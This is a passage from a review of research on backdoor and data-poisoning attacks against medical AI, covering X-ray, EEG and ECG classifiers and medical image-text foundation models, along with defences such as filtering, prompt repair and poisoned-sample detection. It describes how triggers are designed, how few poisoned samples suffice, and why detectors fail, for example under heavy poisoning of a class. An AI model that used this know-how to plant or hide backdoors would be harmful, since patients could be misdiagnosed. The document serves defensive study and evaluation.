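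Yang and colleagues first used a plain white square in the measurements as the trigger. It fooled the classifier 98.1% of the time but visibly damaged the reconstructed image, which scored 0.62 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. They then used an algorithm to design a trigger that strongly affects the diagnosis but has very little effect on the reconstruction. This trigger succeeded 98.4% of the time, and the images scored 0.98.

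The paper gives no baseline, but another of its experiments is a rough substitute. With a much weaker trigger, the success rate dropped to 2.7%. It could not have fallen so low if ordinary errors or healthy scans of the target class had inflated the count. The 98.4% success rate is therefore good evidence that the trigger itself changed the classifier's answers.

The clean accuracy of 99% is less reliable. The researchers assigned images to the training and test sets at random, so slices from one patient could fall into both, a problem that Yagis and colleagues found to be serious in brain MRI. The model may be much less accurate on new patients.

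Yang and colleagues also play down what an attacker needs, writing that hackers only have to gain access to the scanner. The trigger works only because the classifier was trained on triggered data, and designing the trigger took a trained model and the training examples. A real attacker would need access to the model's development and to either the scanner or the connection that carries its data.

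### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into commands, for example to spell words or move a wheelchair. In a 2020 preprint, Meng and colleagues tested backdoors in three kinds of EEG data from such systems. The first came from 16 people using a spelling device, and the classifier had to tell from the brain's response whether the device had made an error. The second, motor imagery, came from 14 people who imagined moving either the right hand or both feet. The third, P300, came from eight people, four of them disabled, who watched images flash on a screen. The P300 is a brain response that follows an image the person is waiting for.

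The trigger was a train of brief pulses, similar to common electrical interference. The researchers took recordings from one person, added the pulses, assigned the target label, and mixed the recordings into the training data at a rate of 10%. They then tested the model on a different person whose data was not used in training, and repeated this for 70 to 150 combinations of people per dataset. This design is stronger than that of the heartbeat study, in which the same patient supplied both training and test beats. The researchers also tested every trigger on models without a backdoor.

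The table shows some of the results. EEGNet and DeepCNN are neural networks. The others are traditional methods, which combine the electrode signals using a fixed statistical procedure (xDAWN or CSP) and then apply logistic regression, a simple classifier.

| Data and model | Pulse strength | Baseline success rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, EEGNet | Middle | 0.65% | 97.57% | 0.664 |
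| P300, xDAWN | Middle | 6.59% | 98.96% | 0.602 |
| Spelling errors, DeepCNN | High | 28.26% | 98.70% | 0.635 |
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | Middle | 2.26% | 56.29% | 0.617 |
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | High | 4.98% | 86.56% | 0.621 |
| Motor imagery, CSP | High | 0.71% | 37.51% | 0.501 |

The P300 result for EEGNet is among the clearest demonstrations of a backdoor in medical or bioelectric data, because the same pulses had almost no effect on a clean model. The DeepCNN result has a slightly higher success rate but is weaker evidence, since the pulses pushed a clean DeepCNN model to the target answer in 28% of cases. The backdoor therefore added about 70 percentage points.

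Most of the baselines are surprisingly low. The clean CSP model classified only 54% of motor imagery trials correctly, and the two classes were equally common, so it should have misclassified many right-hand trials as "both feet", the target class. Yet its baseline is below 1%. Either the model classified nearly every trial as "right hand", or Meng and colleagues counted only trials that it had classified correctly before they added the pulses. The second explanation seems more likely. If so, the baseline measures how much the pulses disturb a clean model and excludes its ordinary errors, and the success rates would be stricter than those in studies that count every error as a success.

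The models had low accuracy on clean data, so the results are limited evidence about useful devices. Most models scored between 0.6 and 0.67, partly because they had to classify brain signals from people who weren't in the training data. The P300 scores are especially hard to interpret because only one of the six images was the target, so a program that always answered "non-target" would have a plain accuracy of about 83%. The 2023 journal version switched to balanced accuracy, which removes this distortion by averaging the accuracy for each class.

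The researchers conclude that poisoning hardly changed clean accuracy. That holds for most of their tests, but at the lowest pulse strength on the P300 data, accuracy dropped enough that a developer might well notice, from 0.667 to 0.563 for EEGNet and from 0.638 to 0.480 for the xDAWN model.

The attacks used few poisoned recordings. The motor imagery attack used 160, all from one person. On the P300 data, poisoning 1% of the recordings, or about 58, was enough for an average success rate of 80% against EEGNet. On the other two datasets, the attack needed 6% poisoned data to reach a 60% success rate.

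### Whether traditional methods resist

Meng and colleagues write that the CSP model seemed more resilient than the others, and they repeat this in the journal version, which used a lower poisoning rate of 5% and motor imagery data from different volunteers. Two findings suggest that this resilience is not a general property, so developers may not be able to protect themselves by choosing an older method.

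The first is the xDAWN model, another traditional method, which was as easy to attack as the networks. The second comes from a further test in the preprint, in which success against CSP rose from about 26% to about 87% when the researchers added the pulse to only a tenth of the electrodes. CSP looks for combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs between the two classes, and a pulse identical on every electrode probably contributes little to such differences.

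The resilience thus depended on where the attacker placed the pulse. It also had little value in the original experiment, because the model's clean accuracy of 0.50 on two equally common classes was no better than chance.

Meng and colleagues also report effective attacks on three EEG datasets using the filter from their 2024 study, rather than a pulse, as the trigger.

Success also depends on which recordings the attacker poisons. *Active Poisoning* (2024) examined EEG models that developers build by transfer learning, which reuses other people's data or models. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a sine-wave trigger worked on one network 79.5% of the time when the researchers poisoned recordings at random, and 97.3% on average when they chose the recordings by various criteria. For EEGNet the gain was smaller, from 92.3% to 97.1%. Clean accuracy was about the same either way. The poisoning rate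 alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack was, because a careful attacker can do more with the same number of recordings.

More accurate EEG models have proved just as vulnerable. In *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, accepted in 2025, Li, Yang and colleagues attacked four kinds of network on three motor imagery datasets before testing a defence. The networks' accuracy on clean data ranged from 82% to 92%, and the attacks succeeded 92% to 98% of the time. Accuracy was probably higher than in Meng and colleagues' study because one of the datasets comes from a single volunteer, so the model for that dataset had the easier task of classifying signals from the same brain it was trained on.

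Li and colleagues give no baselines. They list EEGNet's clean accuracy as 89.58% for every combination of three trigger types and four poisoning rates. Twelve separately trained models are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so this looks like one measurement, possibly from a clean model. Their study shows that triggers work in accurate EEG networks, but not that accuracy stays the same as the poisoning rate rises.

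### Signals compared with images

The most obvious difference between medical images and brain signals is time. An attacker gets a complete image file, whereas a signal arrives moment by moment. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), a review, lists four resulting obstacles for attacks on EEG. An adversarial perturbation may fit only one recording, and it may have to differ from electrode to electrode. Calculating it can require the whole recording, including parts that haven't arrived yet, and the attacker must add it at exactly the right moment.

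These obstacles protect against adversarial examples much better than against backdoors, because a backdoor trigger can be a simple repeating pattern that the attacker fixes in advance. Meng and colleagues varied the starting point of the pulses in the poisoned recordings so that the model would learn to respond to the pulses whenever they began. The attack's success rate remained far above the baseline. The review calls this the most practical attack on brain-computer interfaces up to that time, although the researchers added the pulses by computer and left tests with real hardware for later.

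EEG voltages are tiny, and recordings routinely pick up interference from power lines or muscles, so a faint pulse arouses little suspicion. But this interference also means that a trigger must be strong enough for the model to detect. On the P300 data, pulses of less than 1% of the raw signal's typical variation were enough. The motor imagery attack needed pulses about as large as that variation, which is too large to be called faint.

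Routine EEG processing gives the defender a modest advantage. An X-ray classifier may do little more to an image than resize it, but EEG software normally removes slow drifts and high frequencies before classification, which would also remove a trigger outside the remaining band. The pulses in the experiments survived this filtering. Another routine step subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one. This would cancel a pulse that is identical on every electrode, but not one on only a few.

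Human review is another safeguard, but it is less reliable for EEG than for X-rays. A radiologist usually looks at the X-ray that the software has classified, while users of a brain-computer interface seldom see the raw signal. How much this helps an attacker depends on the task. *Professor X* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that experts can recognise an epileptic seizure by its spikes and sharp waves, so a seizure recording labelled "normal" could reveal the attack.

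Their answer is a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels correct. They take a real EEG recording from the target class and mix some of its frequencies into other recordings of the same class. The shapes that an expert looks for still match the label. They report that the attack worked on recordings of emotions, imagined movements and epilepsy. It can also make the model predict any class, using a different trigger for each.

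Liu and colleagues consider the earlier pulses easy to detect because they markedly change the signal's frequency spectrum. Meng and colleagues judged that their poisoned recordings looked like normal EEG. Both can be right, since a person looking at the trace may miss a pulse that a simple check of the spectrum would find, so it matters whether anyone runs that check on training data.

In the printed algorithm, the clean-label attack chooses electrodes and frequencies by training models on the developer's data and scoring them on the test recordings. An attacker who only contributes data to a public collection would have access to neither. If the experiments followed this procedure, they tested an attacker with more knowledge than the stated threat model allows.

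Differences between people and between days also make EEG systems harder to defend. Li and colleagues note that brain structure, tiredness and mood all alter the EEG, which makes a normal recording hard to define. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, add that medication, disease and electrode contact change the signal between sessions, and that developers often have to recalibrate their models. They warn that users may therefore blame natural drift for errors that an attacker has caused. A sudden failure in a hospital's X-ray classifier would have fewer innocent explanations.

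The same variety could hinder attackers, since electrode layouts and sampling rates differ between laboratories and a trigger made for one format may not work in another. Differences between people were a smaller obstacle in the 2020 experiments, where poisoned recordings from one person created a backdoor that worked on others.

### Health records, EEG foundation models and the gap on ECG

Health-record classifiers can also have backdoors. Joe and colleagues used the pattern of missing values in a record as the trigger, so an attacker doesn't have to enter any implausible measurements.

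EEG developers have begun to use foundation models, large networks pre-trained on many different recordings, and adapt them to their own tasks. These models renew the concern about tampered pre-trained models, with more users depending on each model. Direct evidence is scarce. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), one of the closest experiments, tested adversarial examples rather than backdoors. Its attackers had a public EEG model and a small set of labelled recordings, but no access to the private models that others had built from the public one. Inputs designed against the public model still misled the private ones, including some whose developers had fine-tuned every layer.

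Fine-tuned models evidently keep some weaknesses of the model they came from. They may not keep a backdoor, however, because a backdoor depends on one learned association that further training might erase. Bagley and colleagues cite research on language models in which the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack hardly grew with model size. They argue that developers should expect the same of neural foundation models until someone shows otherwise. This is a reasonable precaution, but it rests on an analogy with language models.

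There is less evidence on ECG than on images or EEG. It still consists mainly of the two heartbeat networks that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2020, and only one of them gave a convincing result. In later work, *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) injected misleading signals into sensor readings, but these were adversarial examples and the classifier had no backdoor.

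The EEG results make an ECG backdoor plausible, since both signals are voltages recorded over time and similar networks can classify them. But EEG results can't show how well an ECG backdoor would work. Doctors learn to read the regular shape of a heartbeat, and clinicians often look at a patient's trace, so they may be more likely to notice a trigger in an ECG. An informative ECG study would test on patients whose data weren't used in training and would run the same triggers through a clean model, as Meng and colleagues did for EEG.

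## Whether triggers survive filtering, repair and detection

Most of the attack success rates on X-rays, CT scans and brain signals come from undefended models. Someone who suspects a backdoor can alter each input before it reaches the model, try to repair the model, or search the training data for poisoned examples. Each defence relies on an assumption about how backdoors work, and most need access that a hospital may not have.

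### What each kind of defence assumes

| Defence | Assumption | What the defender needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs (blurring, compression) | The trigger is more fragile than the signs of disease | Control of inputs before they reach the model | Hospital or developer |
| Pruning | Neurons that serve the trigger are idle on clean inputs | The weights and some clean inputs | Developer, or a hospital that runs an open model |
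| Fine-tuning | Further training on clean examples overwrites the backdoor | The weights and labelled clean examples | Developer, or a hospital that runs an open model |
| Prompt repair | The backdoor is in a small add-on, and the main model is sound | The model, the suspect add-on and a few labelled clean examples | Developer, or a hospital that runs an open model |
| Searching the training data | Poisoned examples look unusual inside the network compared with others of the same label | The whole training set and the trained weights | Developer only |
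| Defence during training | The network learns the trigger sooner than the disease | Full control of training | Developer only |

Of the 183 defences that *SoK* surveys, nearly 60% act on a finished model, one third act during training, and fewer than 5% act before training. A hospital that buys a product can use only defences that act on a finished model.

Defences during training exploit how quickly a network learns the trigger. Jiang, Ma and colleagues attach a small second classifier to the network's early layers (*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, 2024). After a short warm-up, they set aside the 20% of training examples whose loss fell fastest, since these should include most of the poisoned ones. They train the second classifier on these examples and remove it when training ends. Zhu, Wang and colleagues add a simple side path that learns the trigger before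 the main path does, and delete it afterwards (*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, 2026). Their method needs no examples known to be clean.

Researchers have built most defences for photographs. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues found none designed for time series, such as ECG and EEG recordings. *TimeGuard* (2026) still describes the area as largely unexplored, although Li and colleagues have since developed a pruning method for EEG networks.

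### A backdoor in a medical foundation model

The fullest medical tests of filtering and repair concern foundation models that link images with text. Such a model has two networks. One turns a scan into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a sentence such as "A histopathology image of" followed by the name of a class. The classifier picks the class whose sentence best matches the scan:

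$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x),\,f_T(t_i)\big)$$

Here f_I and f_T are the image and text networks, x is the scan, t_i is the sentence for class i, and sim measures how closely two lists of numbers agree. In prompt learning, a developer replaces the fixed words around the class name with adjustable numbers, called the prompt, and trains only those while the two large networks stay frozen. This suits medicine because it takes few images and little computing power.

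In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a small adjustment is enough to plant a backdoor. In their threat model, a hospital sends a few labelled images to a service provider, which returns a prompt made for the hospital's task. A malicious provider could tamper with that prompt. The trigger combines a small visible patch with noise too faint to see, and the researchers trained the noise together with the prompt.

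The researchers attacked four models. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP classified chest X-rays from the COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC datasets. PLIP and QuiltNet classified histopathology images, which show tissue under a microscope, from the Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath datasets. The researchers trained each prompt on only 32 images per class. On the X-ray datasets, the attack succeeded between 96.5% and 100% of the time. On Kather, which has nine classes, they report success above 90% with eight poisoned images out of 288. They call this a 5% poisoning rate, but eight out of 288 is 2.8%. At a rate of 1%, success on Kather fell to 58.6%.

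Older triggers gave mixed results. The plain patch from *BadNets*, combined with prompt learning, succeeded on at least 94% of X-rays with BioMedCLIP but on no more than 51% with MedCLIP.

Hanif and colleagues report that the attack leaves accuracy on clean images roughly unchanged. Their figures support this for most X-ray settings, but MedCLIP's accuracy on clean MIMIC images fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, a loss that ordinary testing could reveal. Even without an attack, BioMedCLIP classified only 35.1% of MIMIC images correctly.

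The researchers report no baseline success rate. This omission matters more than usual because they optimised the faint noise against the frozen networks, which is also how attackers make adversarial examples. The noise might therefore mislead even a model whose prompt was trained without poisoned images.

### Moving the backdoor to another model

Hospitals use different foundation models, and developers share prompts online. In *BAPLe++*, a follow-up study, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used the prompt and trigger made for one model, unchanged, on another. They compared the result with that of an attack made for the second model.

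Transferring the backdoor from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP lowered its success rate by less than 10 percentage points compared with a direct attack, but the drop was considerable in the other direction. Between the two histopathology models, direction made little difference, and transfer depended mainly on the dataset. It was weakest on Kather, while on DigestPath the success rate barely fell.

On DigestPath, however, the transferred prompt also had substantially lower clean accuracy than a prompt made for the receiving model. A hospital that tested it on a few of its own images would have a reason to reject it, even if it did not suspect an attack. The change in clean accuracy matters as much as the change in attack success, because the danger is greatest when a transferred prompt works well on clean images and keeps its backdoor.

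### Four filters compared with prompt repair

Khan and colleagues then tested defences on all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Their filters included blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering and pixel deflection. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and pixel deflection swaps some pixels for nearby ones.

Their own method repairs the prompt. The defender keeps the suspect prompt as a reference and trains a new one on a small set of clean labelled images. The training objective rewards correct diagnoses and distance from the suspect prompt:

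$$\min_p\;\Big[\,L_{\text{clean}}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big\|f_T(t'_i)-f_T(t_i)\big\|^2\Big]$$

L_clean is the loss on the clean images, and c is the number of classes. The sum measures how far the new sentence for each class, t_i, is from the suspect one, t'_i, inside the text network.

The table compares repair with whichever filter reduced attack success most in each setting. "Clean" means clean accuracy.

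| Model and dataset | Attack success, no defence (clean) | Best filter (clean) | Prompt repair (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 99.6% (81.3%) | Median: 52.2% (78.9%) | 5.1% (83.3%) |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.5% (61.0%) | Deflection: 31.8% (34.3%) | 33.4% (68.0%) |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1% (47.2%) | Deflection: 47.6% (32.5%) | 19.2% (50.5%) |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 100% (84.1%) | Deflection: 56.8% (49.1%) | 54.4% (83.4%) |
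| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.9% (63.6%) | Deflection: 51.4% (40.7%) | 30.8% (57.7%) |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6% (36.8%) | Deflection: 53.9% (22.5%) | 42.5% (35.9%) |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2% (87.8%) | Deflection: 42.6% (25.9%) | 21.2% (94.3%) |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4% (83.4%) | JPEG: 74.2% (82.7%) | 46.6% (83.7%) |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8% (90.2%) | JPEG: 87.4% (74.9%) | 36.9% (90.7%) |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5% (89.3%) | JPEG: 45.3% (77.5%) | 66.6% (96.2%) |
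| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5% (81.0%) | JPEG: 68.7% (72.3%) | 51.6% (86.9%) |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0% (90.3%) | JPEG: 60.2% (92.0%) | 66.4% (90.5%) |

Repair gave the lowest attack success in nine of the twelve settings and usually kept or improved clean accuracy. On average, it cut attack success from 96% to 40%. Average success was still 66% after JPEG compression, 72% after blurring and 81% after median filtering. Pixel deflection brought it down to 64% but reduced average clean accuracy from 75% to 47%, and in three settings the attack worked slightly or considerably better than it had before the filter was applied. No filter brought attack success below 45% without lowering clean accuracy by at least five points.

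These are large improvements over having no defence, but a trigger that still works 40% of the time is a serious weakness. Repair reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in only one setting.

After repair, the trigger still caused QuiltNet to assign 66.6% of Kather images to the target class. Ordinary mistakes can't account for this, because the repaired model classified 96.2% of clean Kather images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine classes, only about 0.5% of images would land in any one target class by mistake.

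That result is surprising because the repaired prompt was trained only on clean images. The trigger probably works partly as an adversarial example against the frozen image network, which prompt repair doesn't change. If so, some of the original attack's success did not come from a backdoor, and no change to the prompt would remove it. The repaired prompt is the closest either study has to a clean baseline, but it is imperfect because its training pushed it away from the suspect prompt. Testing the same triggers on an ordinary clean prompt would show whether this explanation is correct.

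A defender with enough clean images to repair a suspect prompt may not need to keep it, because they could train a new one instead. Khan and colleagues found that the gains in clean accuracy disappeared when they trained a new prompt, but their main results don't include its attack success rate.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a related method that does not use the suspect prompt as a reference. For each class, it searches for a pattern that pushes images into that class, to reconstruct a possible trigger. Detection needs the model's weights and unlabelled images. A defender who also has a small labelled set can train the model to give correct answers despite the reconstructed pattern, which brought attack success below 10%. The experiment used CLIP, the general model whose design MedCLIP adapts, so it is not evidence about medical images.

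### Finding poisoned X-rays in the training set

A developer who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested two established methods on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of small chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". Both methods compare images that have the same label by their activations, the numbers that a layer inside the trained network produces for each image.

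The spectral signature method computes the average activation for a class and finds the direction in which the class's activations vary most around that average. Each image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. If the trigger is the main difference between poisoned images and the rest, the poisoned images should score highly.

Activation clustering divides each class into two groups of similar images and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Because even a clean class is split in two, Tamang added a rule that the detector flags the smaller group only if it contains no more than 35% of the class. The combined score weights an image's spectral rank within its class and its clustering flag equally.

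Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images by adding a white square in the corner, and trained five networks at each rate. CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes, served as a comparison. AUROC here measures how reliably a detector ranks poisoned images above clean ones. The second column is calculated from the number of images in each class.

| Data and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
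|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28.0% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, poisoning about 47 of 4,708 images was enough for the attack to succeed 98.9% of the time. The baseline was 2.9%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the successes. The detectors also did very well. Clustering found almost every poisoned X-ray and raised no false alarms on the clean training set in any of the five runs.

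The spectral score on X-rays falls from 0.986 to 0.894 largely because Tamang ranked images within their own class, which places the most unusual pneumonia images as high as poisoned images in the "normal" class. Even a detector that put every poisoned image at the top of its class would score only about 0.99, 0.94 and 0.90 at the three rates, almost exactly the values in the table.

### Why the detectors failed on CIFAR-10

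On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images, although the attack worked 97.2% of the time. The likely reason is the 35% limit. Write q for the target class's original share of the training set and p for the poisoning rate. After the attacker relabels images from other classes, the poisoned share of the target class is:

$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

The target class in CIFAR-10 starts with 5,000 images, and the attack adds 5,000 more. Half the class is then poisoned, so the poisoned images are no longer the small minority that the detector looks for:

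$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}000+5{,}000}=50\%$$

In PneumoniaMNIST, the target class is "normal", which starts with 1,214 images. A 10% attack adds 471, which leaves the poisoned share below the limit:

$$\frac{471}{1{,}214+471}\approx 28\%$$

The CIFAR-10 result at 5% supports this explanation. The 2,500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 originals made up 33.3% of the class, just under the limit, and clustering still found 96% of them. Tamang adds that nobody has checked how the method divided the class at 10%, so the two groups may not have matched the clean and poisoned images.

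The limit can't explain why the spectral method also failed, because that method doesn't use it. Tamang offers no reason, but the method's geometry suggests one. When poisoned images are a small part of a class, the class average lies close to the clean images and far from the poisoned ones. If poisoned images make up half the class, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both get similar scores.

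How well these detectors work therefore depends on the poisoned share of the target class, which varies with how common that class is. In a screening dataset where 75% of the images are normal, if an attack poisoned 10% of the dataset with "normal" as its target, the poisoned images would make up only about 12% of that class. The detectors have more trouble catching heavy poisoning of a small class, but counting the images in each class may reveal it. The CIFAR-10 attack doubled one class to 10,000 images while the others shrank, and any developer who knew that the classes should be equal in size would notice.

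Combining the two methods did not always improve detection. Tamang also tried flagging only images that both methods flagged, and in one run on the X-rays this caught 61.7% of the poisoned images, against 100% for clustering alone. The combined rule missed the rest because it considers only the top tenth of each class by spectral score. The "normal" class held 1,449 images in that run, so the rule could catch at most 145 of the 235 poisoned ones, and it caught all 145.

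False alarms varied between runs for no clear reason. In two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged about 3% of the images, and in the other three it flagged none. A developer who ran the check only once might discard about 1,500 good images or wrongly conclude that an attack had taken place.

The X-ray result is strong, but the test was easy. PneumoniaMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than a hospital X-ray, and the trigger was a white patch of nine pixels. Tamang did not test triggers that spread over the whole image, such as the one Feng and colleagues designed. Hanif and colleagues found that images with their trigger do not form a single cluster inside the network, and Khan and colleagues found the same with theirs. Khan and colleagues suggest that clustering may therefore work less well against backdoors in prompts, though they did not run a clustering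 detector. Even if clustering worked, a hospital that received only the finished prompt would have no poisoned images to search.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who expects it. In the 2020 heartbeat study, for example, filtering and pruning were much less effective once the researchers had adapted the attack to them. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries to break the assumption behind the defence, for example by looking for a trigger that survives the filter or one that makes poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network.

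Adaptive tests are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples. Nearly all the original papers included some adaptive test, yet Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences, often with simpler attacks than those in the original papers. No single attack worked against every defence, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Someone has to study each defence and work out which part it depends on.

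Someone who plants a backdoor must usually choose the trigger before the defender chooses a defence, whereas the attackers Tramèr and colleagues considered could examine the defended model before making their inputs. This is a disadvantage for backdoor attackers, but the best-known defences are public, and an attacker can prepare for several at once.

An adaptive attacker was considered for only about 58% of the defences in *SoK*. Tamang leaves adaptive attacks to future work, as do Khan and colleagues, so their results are best read as showing how these defences perform against an attacker who has not prepared for them.

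### What recent critiques found

Testing against weak attackers is one of several problems with the evidence on defences. More than 73% of the defences in *SoK* were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. Most evaluations used visible patches and altered labels. *SoK* also reports more than 3,000 experiments on how much such choices matter, using five attacks on three image datasets, none of them medical.

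The results varied sharply between datasets. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift, which selects training examples that are likely to be clean, reduced attack success to almost zero while the models kept 66% to 80% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, attack success was still 68% when a fifth of the data was poisoned, and clean accuracy was only 9%. Good results on photographs therefore do not reliably predict how the same defence would perform on mammograms or heartbeat recordings.

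Spectral filtering usually preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor working, because some poisoned examples stayed in the training set. On CIFAR-100, average attack success after filtering was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95% at a rate of 20%. Tamang's X-ray result shows that even a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, so a detector that finds most of them may not protect the model. Tamang does not report the attack success rate after removing the flagged images and retraining, which is the useful measure.

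Chance also affected the results. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half the defences. The tables in *BAPLe++* average over target classes but don't show how much results varied between repeated runs, so small differences between two defences in those tables mean little. The *SoK* experiments used each defence's default settings, and the researchers accept that careful tuning might have produced better results.

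A repair can also damage the model in a way that the usual figures hide. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired backdoored image classifiers by six methods, including fine-tuning and pruning, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. They then compared the accuracy of each class before and after. Overall accuracy changes by a weighted sum:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\sum_{c} w_c\,R_c$$

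Here w_c is the share of test images in class c, and R_c is the change in that class's accuracy. A large loss in a rare class hardly changes the total, and gains in other classes can cancel it.

In the worst case, a pruning method cut attack success on CIFAR-100 to 5.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. In most other settings, a different class lost the most accuracy, so a developer can't find the damage by checking the target class alone.

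Suppose melanomas make up 5% of a skin classifier's test images. If repair made the model miss 52 more of every 100 melanomas, overall accuracy would fall by only 2.6 points, and a small gain on ordinary moles could offset even that. Khan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results would not show a similar loss on one kind of tissue.

Song and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, which the 2020 study of medical models never measured separately. Fine-tuning reduced a patch trigger's success from about 90% or more to 3% or less on three sets of photographs and road signs. In the main experiments, it never reduced the success of triggers that change with each image to the researchers' limit of 10%. However, the researchers decided when to stop each repair by measuring success with the real trigger, which a hospital that doesn't know the trigger could not do.

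Repair may reduce an attack's success only temporarily. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that had seemed gone became active again. A developer who trains a repaired model further would need to retest it.

### Defences that have worked on medical data

The strongest positive result comes from searching the training data for poisoned images, which only a developer who has the training set can do. On small chest X-rays with a fixed white patch as the trigger, clustering found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run at the highest poisoning rate.

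The evidence for prompt repair covers more kinds of medical image and comes from tests against a trigger that combines a patch with faint noise. Repair helped in all twelve settings but nearly eliminated the attack in only one. A hospital could use this method if it runs an open foundation model and has a few dozen reliably labelled images per class. Filters helped less against the same trigger, and the strongest filter made the classifiers much less accurate.

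In a 2020 test on bioelectric signals, pruning removed a simple backdoor from a heartbeat classifier with little loss of performance, but a version of the attack designed to withstand pruning survived. This is the only one of these medical tests that used an adaptive attack. Explanation maps have exposed a trigger patch on an X-ray, as described earlier, but they have not exposed a trigger spread over the whole image.

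Hospitals that buy a closed product can use only the weakest of these defences, filtering what they send to the model. Otherwise, they must rely on the supplier's checks and on organisational safeguards.

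## From a laboratory result to a risk for patients

The experiments described so far test whether an attack can work. They don't measure its likelihood, which is how often someone would attempt it and get it into a working hospital system. They also don't measure expected harm, which combines that likelihood with how many patients the attack would reach and how badly it would hurt them. An attack that works 99% of the time in a laboratory may carry almost no expected harm if nobody has a reason to try it. Expected harm could still be considerable for an improbable attack if the targeted model is widely used.

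### What has to happen before a patient comes to harm

For a backdoor to harm a patient, someone with a motive must first gain access to the training data or the model. A developer must then use the tampered data, or a hospital must adopt the tampered model. The backdoor must survive fine-tuning and any defences, and the trigger must get into a patient's scan or recording. Finally, the clinician and any second test must miss the error, and the error must change the patient's treatment.

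A rough formula for one hospital in one year is:

$$H = p\; n\,(s-b)\,(1-c)\,d$$

Here H is the expected number of patients harmed, p is the chance that the hospital runs a backdoored model while someone is using the trigger, and n is the number of diseased patients whose inputs carry the trigger. The attack succeeds at rate s after any defences, compared with a baseline success rate of b. People or other tests catch a share c of the extra errors, and a share d of the remaining errors leads to worse treatment.

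Laboratory studies measure s and sometimes b, but not the other four quantities, which can change the risk to patients enormously. In the invented hospital from the first section, a trigger on 20 patients' scans caused about 17 extra missed diagnoses. If clinicians caught 60% of those and half of the rest led to worse treatment, between three and four patients would come to harm. Across 5,000 such hospitals, an attack rate of one hospital in a thousand per year would harm about 17 patients a year. At a rate of one in a million, the same trigger and classifier would harm about one patient every 60 years.

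The quantities also depend on each other. A hospital employee who plants a backdoor may also be the person who checks the classifier's results, which would lower c for the patients under attack. A clinician's ability to catch errors depends on the product too. The eye-disease program that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed onto the market in 2018 works without a clinician's input, so only a later examination would correct its mistakes.

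### An insider with data and an outsider with a model

The chain has different weak points for an employee who contributes training data and a stranger who uploads a pre-trained model.

| Step | Insider who contributes training data | Outsider who uploads a model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Comes with the job | Open to anyone with an account |
| Adoption | A developer must train on this hospital's data | Developers must choose this model over better-known ones |
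| Survival | The poisoned examples stay in the training set, where the developer can search for them | The backdoor must survive fine-tuning, but the user has no poisoned examples to find |
| Trigger | Can mark scans or recordings at their own hospital | Needs an accomplice, a break-in or a trigger that occurs by itself |
| Human checks | May know the routine or carry out the check | Has no influence on them |
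| Reach | Mostly patients at one hospital | Potentially patients of every user |

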